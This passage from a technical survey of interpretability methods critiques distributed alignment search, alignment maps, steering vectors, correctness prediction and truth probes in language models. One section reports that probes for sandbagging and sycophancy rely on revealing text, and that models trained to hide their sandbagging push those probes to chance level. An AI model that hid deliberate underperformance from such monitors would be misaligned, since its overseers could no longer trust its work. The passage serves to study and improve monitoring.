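The price-tag experiments treat a successful swap as evidence that the model uses the subspace, but a swap can also succeed in a subspace the model does not use. Researchers have explained this failure mainly by studying one small task, called *indirect object identification*. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence.

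The task became a test bed because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced by hand how GPT-2 Small performs it. This early language model gets about 91% of these prompts right. Each of its layers contains *attention heads*, which copy information between tokens, and an *MLP*, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, a running total of 768 numbers per token.

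Wang's group found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that write a signal about the repeated name's position, in effect "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". *Name-mover heads* in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the prompt. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. An experimenter who finds a subspace for the repeated name's position can check it against this account, whereas nobody had such an account of how Alpaca compares prices.

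### A swap that works through a dormant coordinate

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can return a direction that controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. To see how, suppose part of a network holds two numbers, $(a, b)$. On real inputs, $a$ is 1 when a variable is true and $-1$ when it is false, while $b$ is always 0. Later layers read only $b$, so no information about the variable passes through this part, and copying both numbers from one input to another doesn't change the output.

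Now swap along the diagonal $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a source at $(1, 0)$ into a base at $(-1, 0)$. The source's position on this line is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h_{\text{new}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The swap raises $b$ from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Swapping $a$ alone would give $(1, 0)$, which leaves $b$ at 0, and swapping $b$ alone would change nothing because $b$ is 0 for both inputs. The diagonal works because $a$ supplies the difference between the two inputs and $b$ supplies the influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $a$ *causally disconnected*, since it responds to the target but the model doesn't use it, and one like $b$ *dormant*, since it affects the output but doesn't respond to the target. A swap along the diagonal makes them look like a single direction with both properties.

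A search that maximises the effect on the output tends to find this combination. If the direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with the $a$ axis, the swap changes $b$ by $\sin 2\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

The false direction can even have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Makelov and colleagues give a small network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third number carries the input to the output. Take a base with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$. Replacing the base's component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source. This holds for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% even though the direction leaves out the third number.

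### What happened in GPT-2

An MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands its 768 inputs to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to return to 768. This multiplication therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. A change within this subspace, called the *null space* of $W_{\text{out}}$, cannot affect the rest of the model.

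Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. Each test swapped the value along a learned direction between two prompts with the names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model give the wrong name.

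Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of each direction that later computation doesn't read and repeated the swap along the remaining direction. For the MLP, the unread part lies in the null space. The residual stream has no such space because the later components together read all of it, so the team kept only the 192 dimensions that three name-mover heads use to compute where to attend.

| What the swap replaced | Fall in log-odds of the right name (%) | Model switched to the other name (%) |
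|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, same direction without its unread part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP, all 3,072 numbers | −8 | 0 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, same direction without its unread part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream, all 768 numbers | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The log-odds compare the right name with the wrong one. Without a swap, they average about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name became more likely than the right one on average.

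The MLP direction fits the two-number example. It loses most of its effect when the part that later layers can't read is removed, and replacing the whole MLP has no such effect. The parts that later layers can and can't read have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal split that the example predicts. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect when the part that later layers can't read is removed. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the four attention heads that Wang's group had identified write different values to this residual-stream direction for the two name orders.

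In the most convincing control, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, placed at the same position as the real one, and added the change the swap produced to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than before. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's position between the writing and reading heads.

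This suggests the problem is common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, the input to an MLP between them includes the variable. Some direction among the MLP's activations will usually still separate true from false after the non-linear step. Since $W_{\text{out}}$ can produce any vector of 768 numbers, some other direction will write to where the later component reads. DAS only has to combine these two directions. Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the log-odds by 62%, but the effect fell to 17% when the swap treated the read and unread parts separately.

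Makelov and colleagues consider another reading of their results, in which the network uses two subspaces that normally offset each other and the swap disturbs one of them. In the two-number example, these would be the diagonals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which both follow the variable and whose effects on $b$ cancel. They find this reading less likely because the effect appears with random weights, and because exact cancellation in layer after layer would be a strange coincidence. But they concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would decide between the two readings.

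The same mechanism helps explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as earlier researchers had found. ROME changes a single weight matrix so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction of the MLP. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route through a layer, and its success doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

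### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS and run the price-tag experiments. They argue that natural inputs vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful subspace will often lie partly in the null space, and that discovering this reveals something about the network's geometry.

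They support this by applying the null-space test to the three-number network. The correct direction there is the third number, $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, and the part of the correct direction that affects this sum is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is correct.

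The 20% depends on a detail, however. The vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues swap along the *line* that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result even worse for the test. But the arithmetic gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt5} = (1,\ 1.6,\ 1.8),$$

and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. This doesn't rescue the test, because the false direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the same line and passes too. When the output reads a single combination of numbers, there is only one line left to test. The small network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP is a better case, since 768 dimensions survive the multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$, and the learned direction failed there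 even with rescaling.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is more persuasive. They repeated the experiment and found an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Because the model gets the task right more than 90% of the time, they would read 4% as a failure to find anything, so IIA wouldn't have misled a researcher who relied on it. They add that a percentage fall in log-odds can sound impressive when almost nothing has changed. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%.

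But GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% leaves them at about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for a single component, because four heads write the position signal and three read most of it, and replacing one of several contributors rarely changes the final answer. This seems right, but it also means that the experiment on names never produced a convincing false positive by the usual standard. Even the 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP switched the name only 13% of the time.

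The directions for factual recall did switch the answer, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. A direction that simply makes the model give the source's answer would pass that test but probably wouldn't work for other facts. DAS has many adjustable numbers, so it needs many training pairs and separate test pairs, which the experiment on names had.

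Wu and colleagues also used DAS to recover much of what Wang's group had found by hand. The IIA for the position of the repeated name was about 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% in the residual stream after it. Leaving out heads 6 and 10 of that layer, two of the four heads that Wang's group had named, lowered the IIA most. No single head had an IIA above 0%, so the signal depends on several heads together.

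The two groups agree about the data, and both find a good direction in the residual stream and a weak one in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-wrote the published version of the original paper. The three-number network proves that a direction can have perfect IIA even if the network doesn't normally use it. The experiment on names shows the mechanism in a real model, though the effect there is weak enough that IIA would have revealed the problem. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything a layer passes on to later layers, and checking which components write to the subspace and which read from it.

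### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the representation before it swaps coordinates. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, and any invertible function $\phi$ could take its place:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{some coordinates of } \phi(h_s),\ \text{the others of } \phi(h_b)\big).$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call $\phi$ an *alignment map* and ask what happens if it can be arbitrarily complicated. They prove that a network then matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, provided that:

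- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- different inputs always have different representations, at every layer
- at every layer, some representation would produce each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. They hold at least approximately for many language models, although the last one requires perfect performance on the task.

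The theorem is plausible because the map can act like a lookup table. Every input has its own representation, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and store them in separate coordinates. After the swap, it can return a representation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. A network that always solved the price-tag task would then match the midpoint algorithm as well as the one with two comparisons, so a perfect score would not show which algorithm the network uses.

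Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They returned to the hierarchical equality task, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. With a rotation, IIA again dropped sharply in the network's third layer, but with a non-linear map it stayed close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights, which hasn't learned the task.

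The next experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was again the position of the repeated name. For randomly initialised models of every size, a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100%. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A model that couldn't yet solve the task wasn't carrying out the computation that the algorithm describes, so the map must have been doing it. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained models, and these results are separate evidence that the problem is real.

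IIA was low when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training prompts, apparently because the maps had learned how to handle particular names. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalisation should play a central part in judging an alignment. The theorem doesn't cover generalisation, since it shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

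Restricting the map to rotations avoids the trivial matches. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose along with the model's performance on the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. But the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. If a network stored one variable in the length of a two-number vector and another in its angle, no single direction would carry the first variable by itself, and swapping the whole plane would copy both. A linear search would miss a variable that the network uses, while a map to polar coordinates would isolate it. This example is artificial, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly.

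Sutter and colleagues call this choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear map can miss real structure, a powerful map can find structure that isn't there, and no agreed principle determines how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. They proposed control tasks and complexity penalties but never settled on one standard. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the map case by case. They lean towards linear representations because linear scores closely match model performance, but admit they can't formally justify this.

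Linear maps can also score above guessing on a random network, as a rotation did by a small margin in the price-tag task. For a linear subspace, it is therefore worth reporting both a high score on new inputs and a low score on a random network.

### Representations that no input produces

The false direction in the two-number example created the vector $(0, 1)$, which no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that many kinds of intervention create such vectors. For example, if the representations of one class fill a disc of radius 1, a swap can take the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$. The result, $(1, 1)$, is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The only shape that never allows this is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being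 swapped.

Grant and colleagues checked three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two average representations, replacing a representation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS in the price-tag experiment. For each method, they measured the least movement needed to turn the set of natural representations into the set of altered ones. In all three cases, this distance was larger than natural variation between samples would explain.

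Some of this movement is harmless. If the difference lies in directions that the later computation ignores, it can't affect the output. It does harm when it switches on a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues construct. The representation has four numbers, and one unit in the next layer computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

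Class A has the representations $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The unit is 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first member of B gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This raises the unit to 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The decision comes entirely from a unit that is 0 for every real member of A, but an experimenter would conclude that the difference vector carries the class.

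The side effects may not show up in the test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with another number, set by the context, that can make it answer with a third class, C. After the intervention, the network still answers A in some contexts, as intended. In others it answers C, even though those context values would never produce C from a natural representation. An experimenter who tested only the first set of contexts would call the intervention a success. This matters for any subspace that has to work in more than one environment, since nobody can test every context in advance.

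Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the training of DAS. For each swap, the hypothesised algorithm specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The method averages natural representations that have those values, and penalises the swapped representation for its distance from this average:

$$\tfrac12\|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{avg}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{avg}}).$$

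In the two-number example, the average for "true" is $(1, 0)$. The diagonal swap gives $(0, 1)$ and has a penalty of 1, while swapping $a$ alone has a penalty of $-0.5$, the lowest possible value. The term therefore pushes the search away from the diagonal and towards a direction that has no effect on the output. This result would correctly show that the model doesn't use this part for the variable.

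In the price-tag experiment, a small weight on this term made the swapped representations more natural and left IIA unchanged. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces carrying the variables, using artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the distance to the natural representations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces learned with the new term on one group of classes also transferred better to another group than those learned with ordinary DAS training. Across 30 runs, the distance from natural representations explained 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

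This is the most direct evidence that unnatural swaps and poor transfer occur together, but it comes from a small artificial problem with two relevant dimensions. The penalty also treats harmless and harmful differences alike, and a silent unit can switch on even when the distance is small. Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell which differences would undermine a given claim.

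### Steering vectors that behaviour cannot pin down

Many researchers intervene by *steering* a model instead of swapping anything. They add a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the representation of every input. To make a model more polite, they might set $v$ to the average representation of polite texts minus that of rude ones. If the output becomes more polite, that does not by itself show that $v$ is the model's direction for politeness.

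Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the output can't single out one such direction. For small $\alpha$, steering changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of each score with respect to each number in the representation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

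$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and adding $v_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference to the output. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do, so infinitely many vectors steer in the same way.

The algebra is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. The slopes depend on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. For two steering vectors to be equivalent everywhere, their difference must have no effect on *any* prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation and rely on earlier work for the claim that large models have directions with little effect.

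Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and scored the model's output with automatic classifiers. They measured the difference between the two versions in standard deviations and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50, it was between 0.08 and 0.29, and exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

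They also computed steering vectors in two ways, as the difference between averages and as the direction in which the representations vary most. The two vectors never pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between $-0.54$ and $0.32$. Yet their trait scores always differed by less than 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, but the scores differed by only 0.19.

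These results are weaker evidence than one might expect from the algebra. A random direction among thousands is unlikely to have much to do with politeness, so adding it would barely change a politeness classifier's score, even if it changed the output in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the random vectors a length of 1, so their effect also depends on how long the steering vector is. Each comparison is between two steered outputs, which would look alike if neither vector did much. That may be the simplest explanation for the two opposed sentiment vectors. Still, the experiments show that a trait score alone doesn't distinguish these vectors, which undermines the claim that a successful vector must be *the* direction for the trait.

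Venkatesh and Kurapath call for supplementing behavioural tests with structural constraints, which are assumptions that rule out some of the competing vectors. Theorems about recovering hidden variables supply such constraints. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they are allowed to make and which explanations those interventions can't distinguish. For example, if editing a layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, that is evidence of the edit's effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer contains the model's refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work against a new kind of attack.

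Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, reading the signal along each direction can distinguish steering vectors that have the same effect. In the two-number example, adding $(0, 1)$ and adding $(1, 1)$ change the output equally, because later layers ignore $a$. But on real inputs, the reading along the first is always 0, while the reading along the second follows the variable perfectly. Comparing how well they steer therefore gives no reason to prefer the one that tracks the target.

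## Predicting correct answers on unfamiliar inputs

Swap experiments show whether a model uses a subspace, but people who monitor models usually want to know whether an answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed for five tasks and located the algorithms' variables inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly by distributed alignment search on familiar prompts. They then changed the prompts and tested how well those variables predicted which of the model's new answers were right.

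The reasoning is that a model which reliably solves a task probably does so by computing certain variables. If it computes the same variables on an unfamiliar prompt, its answer is probably just as trustworthy. An ordinary probe doesn't justify this trust, because it may detect any feature that happened to correlate with correct answers in training.

### Five tasks and ten changes

| Task | Variable located | Changes to the prompt |
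|---|---|---|
| Price tags: is the price between two bounds? | The two comparisons | A lira sign instead of a dollar sign; typos |
| Indirect objects: which name appears only once? | Whether the answer is the first or second name | Names of Chinese poets, in Chinese; a rephrased question |
| RAVEL: which country is this city in? | The country | A template in another language; example cities all from one country |
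| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | The position of the right option | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
| UnlearnHP: which book is this passage from? | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased question |

In the last task, the prompt contains a passage from a Harry Potter book and instructs the model to pretend it doesn't know the series, so the right response doesn't name it. On familiar prompts, the model got 65% of the exam questions right and between 90% and 98% on the other tasks. The changes don't alter the algorithm that gives the right answer, but they lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

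Each test set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one.

### Trying the variable in other contexts

The first method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Collect a *verified set* of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and locate the variable's subspace on them.
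2. Run the model on the test prompt. Record its answer and the part of its representation that lies in the subspace.
3. Insert that part into the model's run on a prompt from the verified set.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.
5. Repeat with $k$ verified prompts and average the results.

Suppose the test sentence is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the shop. Du Fu decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name. In a verified sentence, Anna and Tom are working at the shop and Anna gives something away, so the answer is the second name, Tom. If the model reached "Li Bai" by computing "the answer is the first name", inserting that value should change its answer to the verified sentence from Tom to Anna. Otherwise, the insertion will probably fail in many of the verified sentences.

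Let $V$ be the content of the subspace and $B$ the background, meaning everything else in the representation. An answer that really depends on $V$ should survive changes to $B$. Because $V$ comes from the test prompt and $B$ from verified prompts drawn independently of it, averaging over the background gives

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(Y = y \mid V = v_{\text{test}},\, B = b_i\big),$$

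where $b_i$ is the background of the $i$th verified prompt and $y$ is the answer predicted for it. When a program can extract the answer from the model's text, each term is simply 1 or 0, so nine successes in ten insertions give a score of 0.9. Otherwise Huang and colleagues use the probabilities of the first few tokens. For price tags, they test each of the two comparisons separately.

The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which are rare when a model is good at a task. Its drawback is that every test answer requires $k$ extra runs of the model.

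The second method, *value probing*, avoids those runs. It trains a linear classifier on the verified set to read the variable's value from the subspace, for example "first name" or "second name". On a test prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value,

$$\max_i\, p(V = v_i \mid h).$$

A representation halfway between "first" and "second" gets a low score, which suggests that the model hasn't settled on either one. Huang and colleagues expected low scores far outside the familiar region too, but a linear classifier with two values gives high scores there because its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. If "first" normally lies at 1 and "second" at −1, an unusual representation at 10 gets a near-perfect score.

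### Results on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones. A *confidence score* is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. A *correctness probe* is a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers. Its input here is the representation at the last token of the prompt. The table shows AUROC for familiar prompts and seven of the ten changes. Each row uses the best of four versions of the confidence score.

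| Task | Prompt | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price tags | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| | Lira sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities | Familiar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| | Another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
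| | Examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions | Familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | Misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| | Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The pattern is clearest with the price tags. The correctness probe was the best method on familiar prompts, but changing one currency symbol cut its score from 0.96 to 0.63. The same change lowered counterfactual simulation's score by only 0.05. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC across all ten was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

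The advantage varies a lot. On the changed prompts in the table, counterfactual simulation beat the better of confidence and the correctness probe by more than 0.2 with the lira sign and the Chinese names. It won by 0.03 to 0.07 on four other changes and lost by 0.07 on longer passages. On familiar exam questions, it did slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the algorithm covers little of what these questions involve, since questions on law and algebra share only the multiple-choice format.

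A further experiment on cities varied the size of the change. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72% and the score for confidence dropped to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The extra computation for counterfactual simulation therefore adds little when the change is mild.

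Value probing was much less reliable. It scored 0.60 on familiar city prompts, which is close to guessing, perhaps because the classifier has to tell apart up to 158 countries.

These comparisons change both the method and the part of the network. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues also trained a correctness probe at the place where they had located the variable. For price tags, indirect objects and cities, this probe averaged 0.92 on familiar prompts, against 0.89 for the one at the last token. On the six changes to those tasks, the averages were 0.81 and 0.70. Someone with only the familiar data would therefore have had little reason to choose the probe that did better on the changed tasks.

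This is good evidence for probing at a location the model uses, but it doesn't show that the subspace itself matters. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the variable is at the last token and the two probes had nearly identical scores, so the probe at the variable's location probably read the whole representation there. Of the methods tested, only counterfactual simulation and value probing clearly depend on the subspace.

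### From use to correctness

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal how it will behave, though their data show that use isn't sufficient. Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some in early layers strongly affected the output and still predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. This is probably because the model computes these early variables properly whether or not it answers correctly. For instance, a model can read a price correctly and then compare it with the wrong bound.

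A model can also store the wrong value for a variable and use it consistently. Suppose it places a Guyanese city in Suriname and stores "Suriname" cleanly in the country subspace. Inserting that value into verified prompts will produce "Suriname" every time, so the wrong answer will get a perfect score. Counterfactual simulation can detect answers that don't come from the variable, or that come from a weak or garbled value, but not answers that come from a wrong value stored cleanly.

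The results limit how common such mistakes could have been. If a fraction $f$ of wrong answers receive the same scores as right ones, AUROC can't exceed $1 - f/2$. For cities with examples from one country, AUROC was 0.93, so at most about 14% of the errors could be of this kind. For exam questions with a misleading option, it was 0.81, so up to 38% could be. AUROC could be lower than either value for a model that had picked up more false beliefs in training.

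The method is also limited because it requires an algorithm for the task. Anyone who can write down the algorithm for price tags or indirect objects can run it on the prompt and check the model's answer without looking inside the model. These two tasks show the largest gains in the table, so those gains are better evidence for the principle than for the method's usefulness. The cities and exam question tasks are more realistic, because the algorithm describes how the model turns stored knowledge into an answer without supplying that knowledge. The gains on changed prompts for those tasks were 0.03 to 0.07.

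The verified set also determines what counts as the right procedure. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that don't alter that procedure. If the bounds were in dollars and the price in yen, a model that compared only the numbers would follow the verified algorithm and get the wrong answer, even though its comparison variables would still transfer perfectly.

A variable may also predict correct answers on unfamiliar inputs even if the model doesn't use it. The general truth direction of Ying and colleagues, described earlier, classified many kinds of statement well, although steering along it slightly hurt the model's answers. For monitoring, the evidence supports only the claim that a variable the model uses is more likely to predict correctly on unfamiliar inputs than a feature chosen for its accuracy on familiar ones.

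### Probes that read the text around the behaviour

The correctness probe collapsed on a new currency sign, and other probes also do worse when the text changes. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In many test sets, the text itself reveals the behaviour. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may mention its plan in its reasoning. Filtering out the tokens that reveal the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

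Filtering also leaves a probe with less input, which could explain part of the drop. A second experiment avoids this problem by using models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probes scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and the bias probes scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. The special training may have changed how the models represent the behaviour, but 0.51 is no better than guessing, and monitors are meant to catch models that hide their sandbagging.

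Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, similarly criticize probes for kinds of reasoning, though their main result is weaker than it looks. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the part of the representation that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy dropped to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

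But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so the dataset labels and the reasoning labels are identical. Removing what the dataset predicts therefore subtracts each group's average representation. This makes the three averages equal, so a linear probe could not separate the groups even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the step may remove real signal. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect under a milder control that kept only the two benchmarks with four options per question.

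The experiment does show that the original 100% was uninformative, because the data couldn't distinguish reasoning from format. The paper's other tests are weak evidence for format. Pushing the representation from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40% of the answers tried, against 32% for random directions, but with at most 15 problems the difference means little. The paper recommends using deductive and inductive problems with the same format and vocabulary, which would settle the question.

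Some probes fail because of where they read the signal, not because they rely on a correlate of the target. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that an ordinary typo sharply rotates the representation at the affected token, which breaks probes that read only that position. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, and reading slightly later repairs the probe because the signal is still intact.

### What became of truth directions

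Researchers seeking a stable signal of correctness have focused on *truth directions*, which separate true statements from false ones. As described earlier, probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that this happens because truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, spanned by a general direction $g$ and a direction $q$ whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues describe and re-examine this explanation.

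Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an average that all statements share, the representation within this subspace is then

$$h \approx t\,g + t\,s\,q.$$

A probe trained only on plain statements learns roughly the direction $g + q$. On a negated statement it reads

$$t\,(g - q)\cdot(g + q) = t\,\big(\|g\|^2 - \|q\|^2\big).$$

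The probe therefore works only if $g$ is longer than $q$. If $q$ is longer, the probe gives reversed answers, and if the two are equally long, it gives no information about negated statements. This agrees with the earlier measurements, in which $q$ dominated in early layers and $g$ in deeper ones.

Bürger's group had analysed only layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how it represents truth. This is fairly good news for someone building a monitor, since using a deeper layer largely removes the problem with negation.

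Even at layer 25, a probe trained on plain statements about cities didn't work on every kind of statement. It worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the model did represent whether these statements were true, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

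When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question. Yet the question also made some probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 with it. Harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the failures. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

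*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in presentation degrade truth signals across several probing methods, model families and datasets. The signals degraded even when the model usually answered correctly on standard tests, so good benchmark performance doesn't guarantee a stable internal signal.

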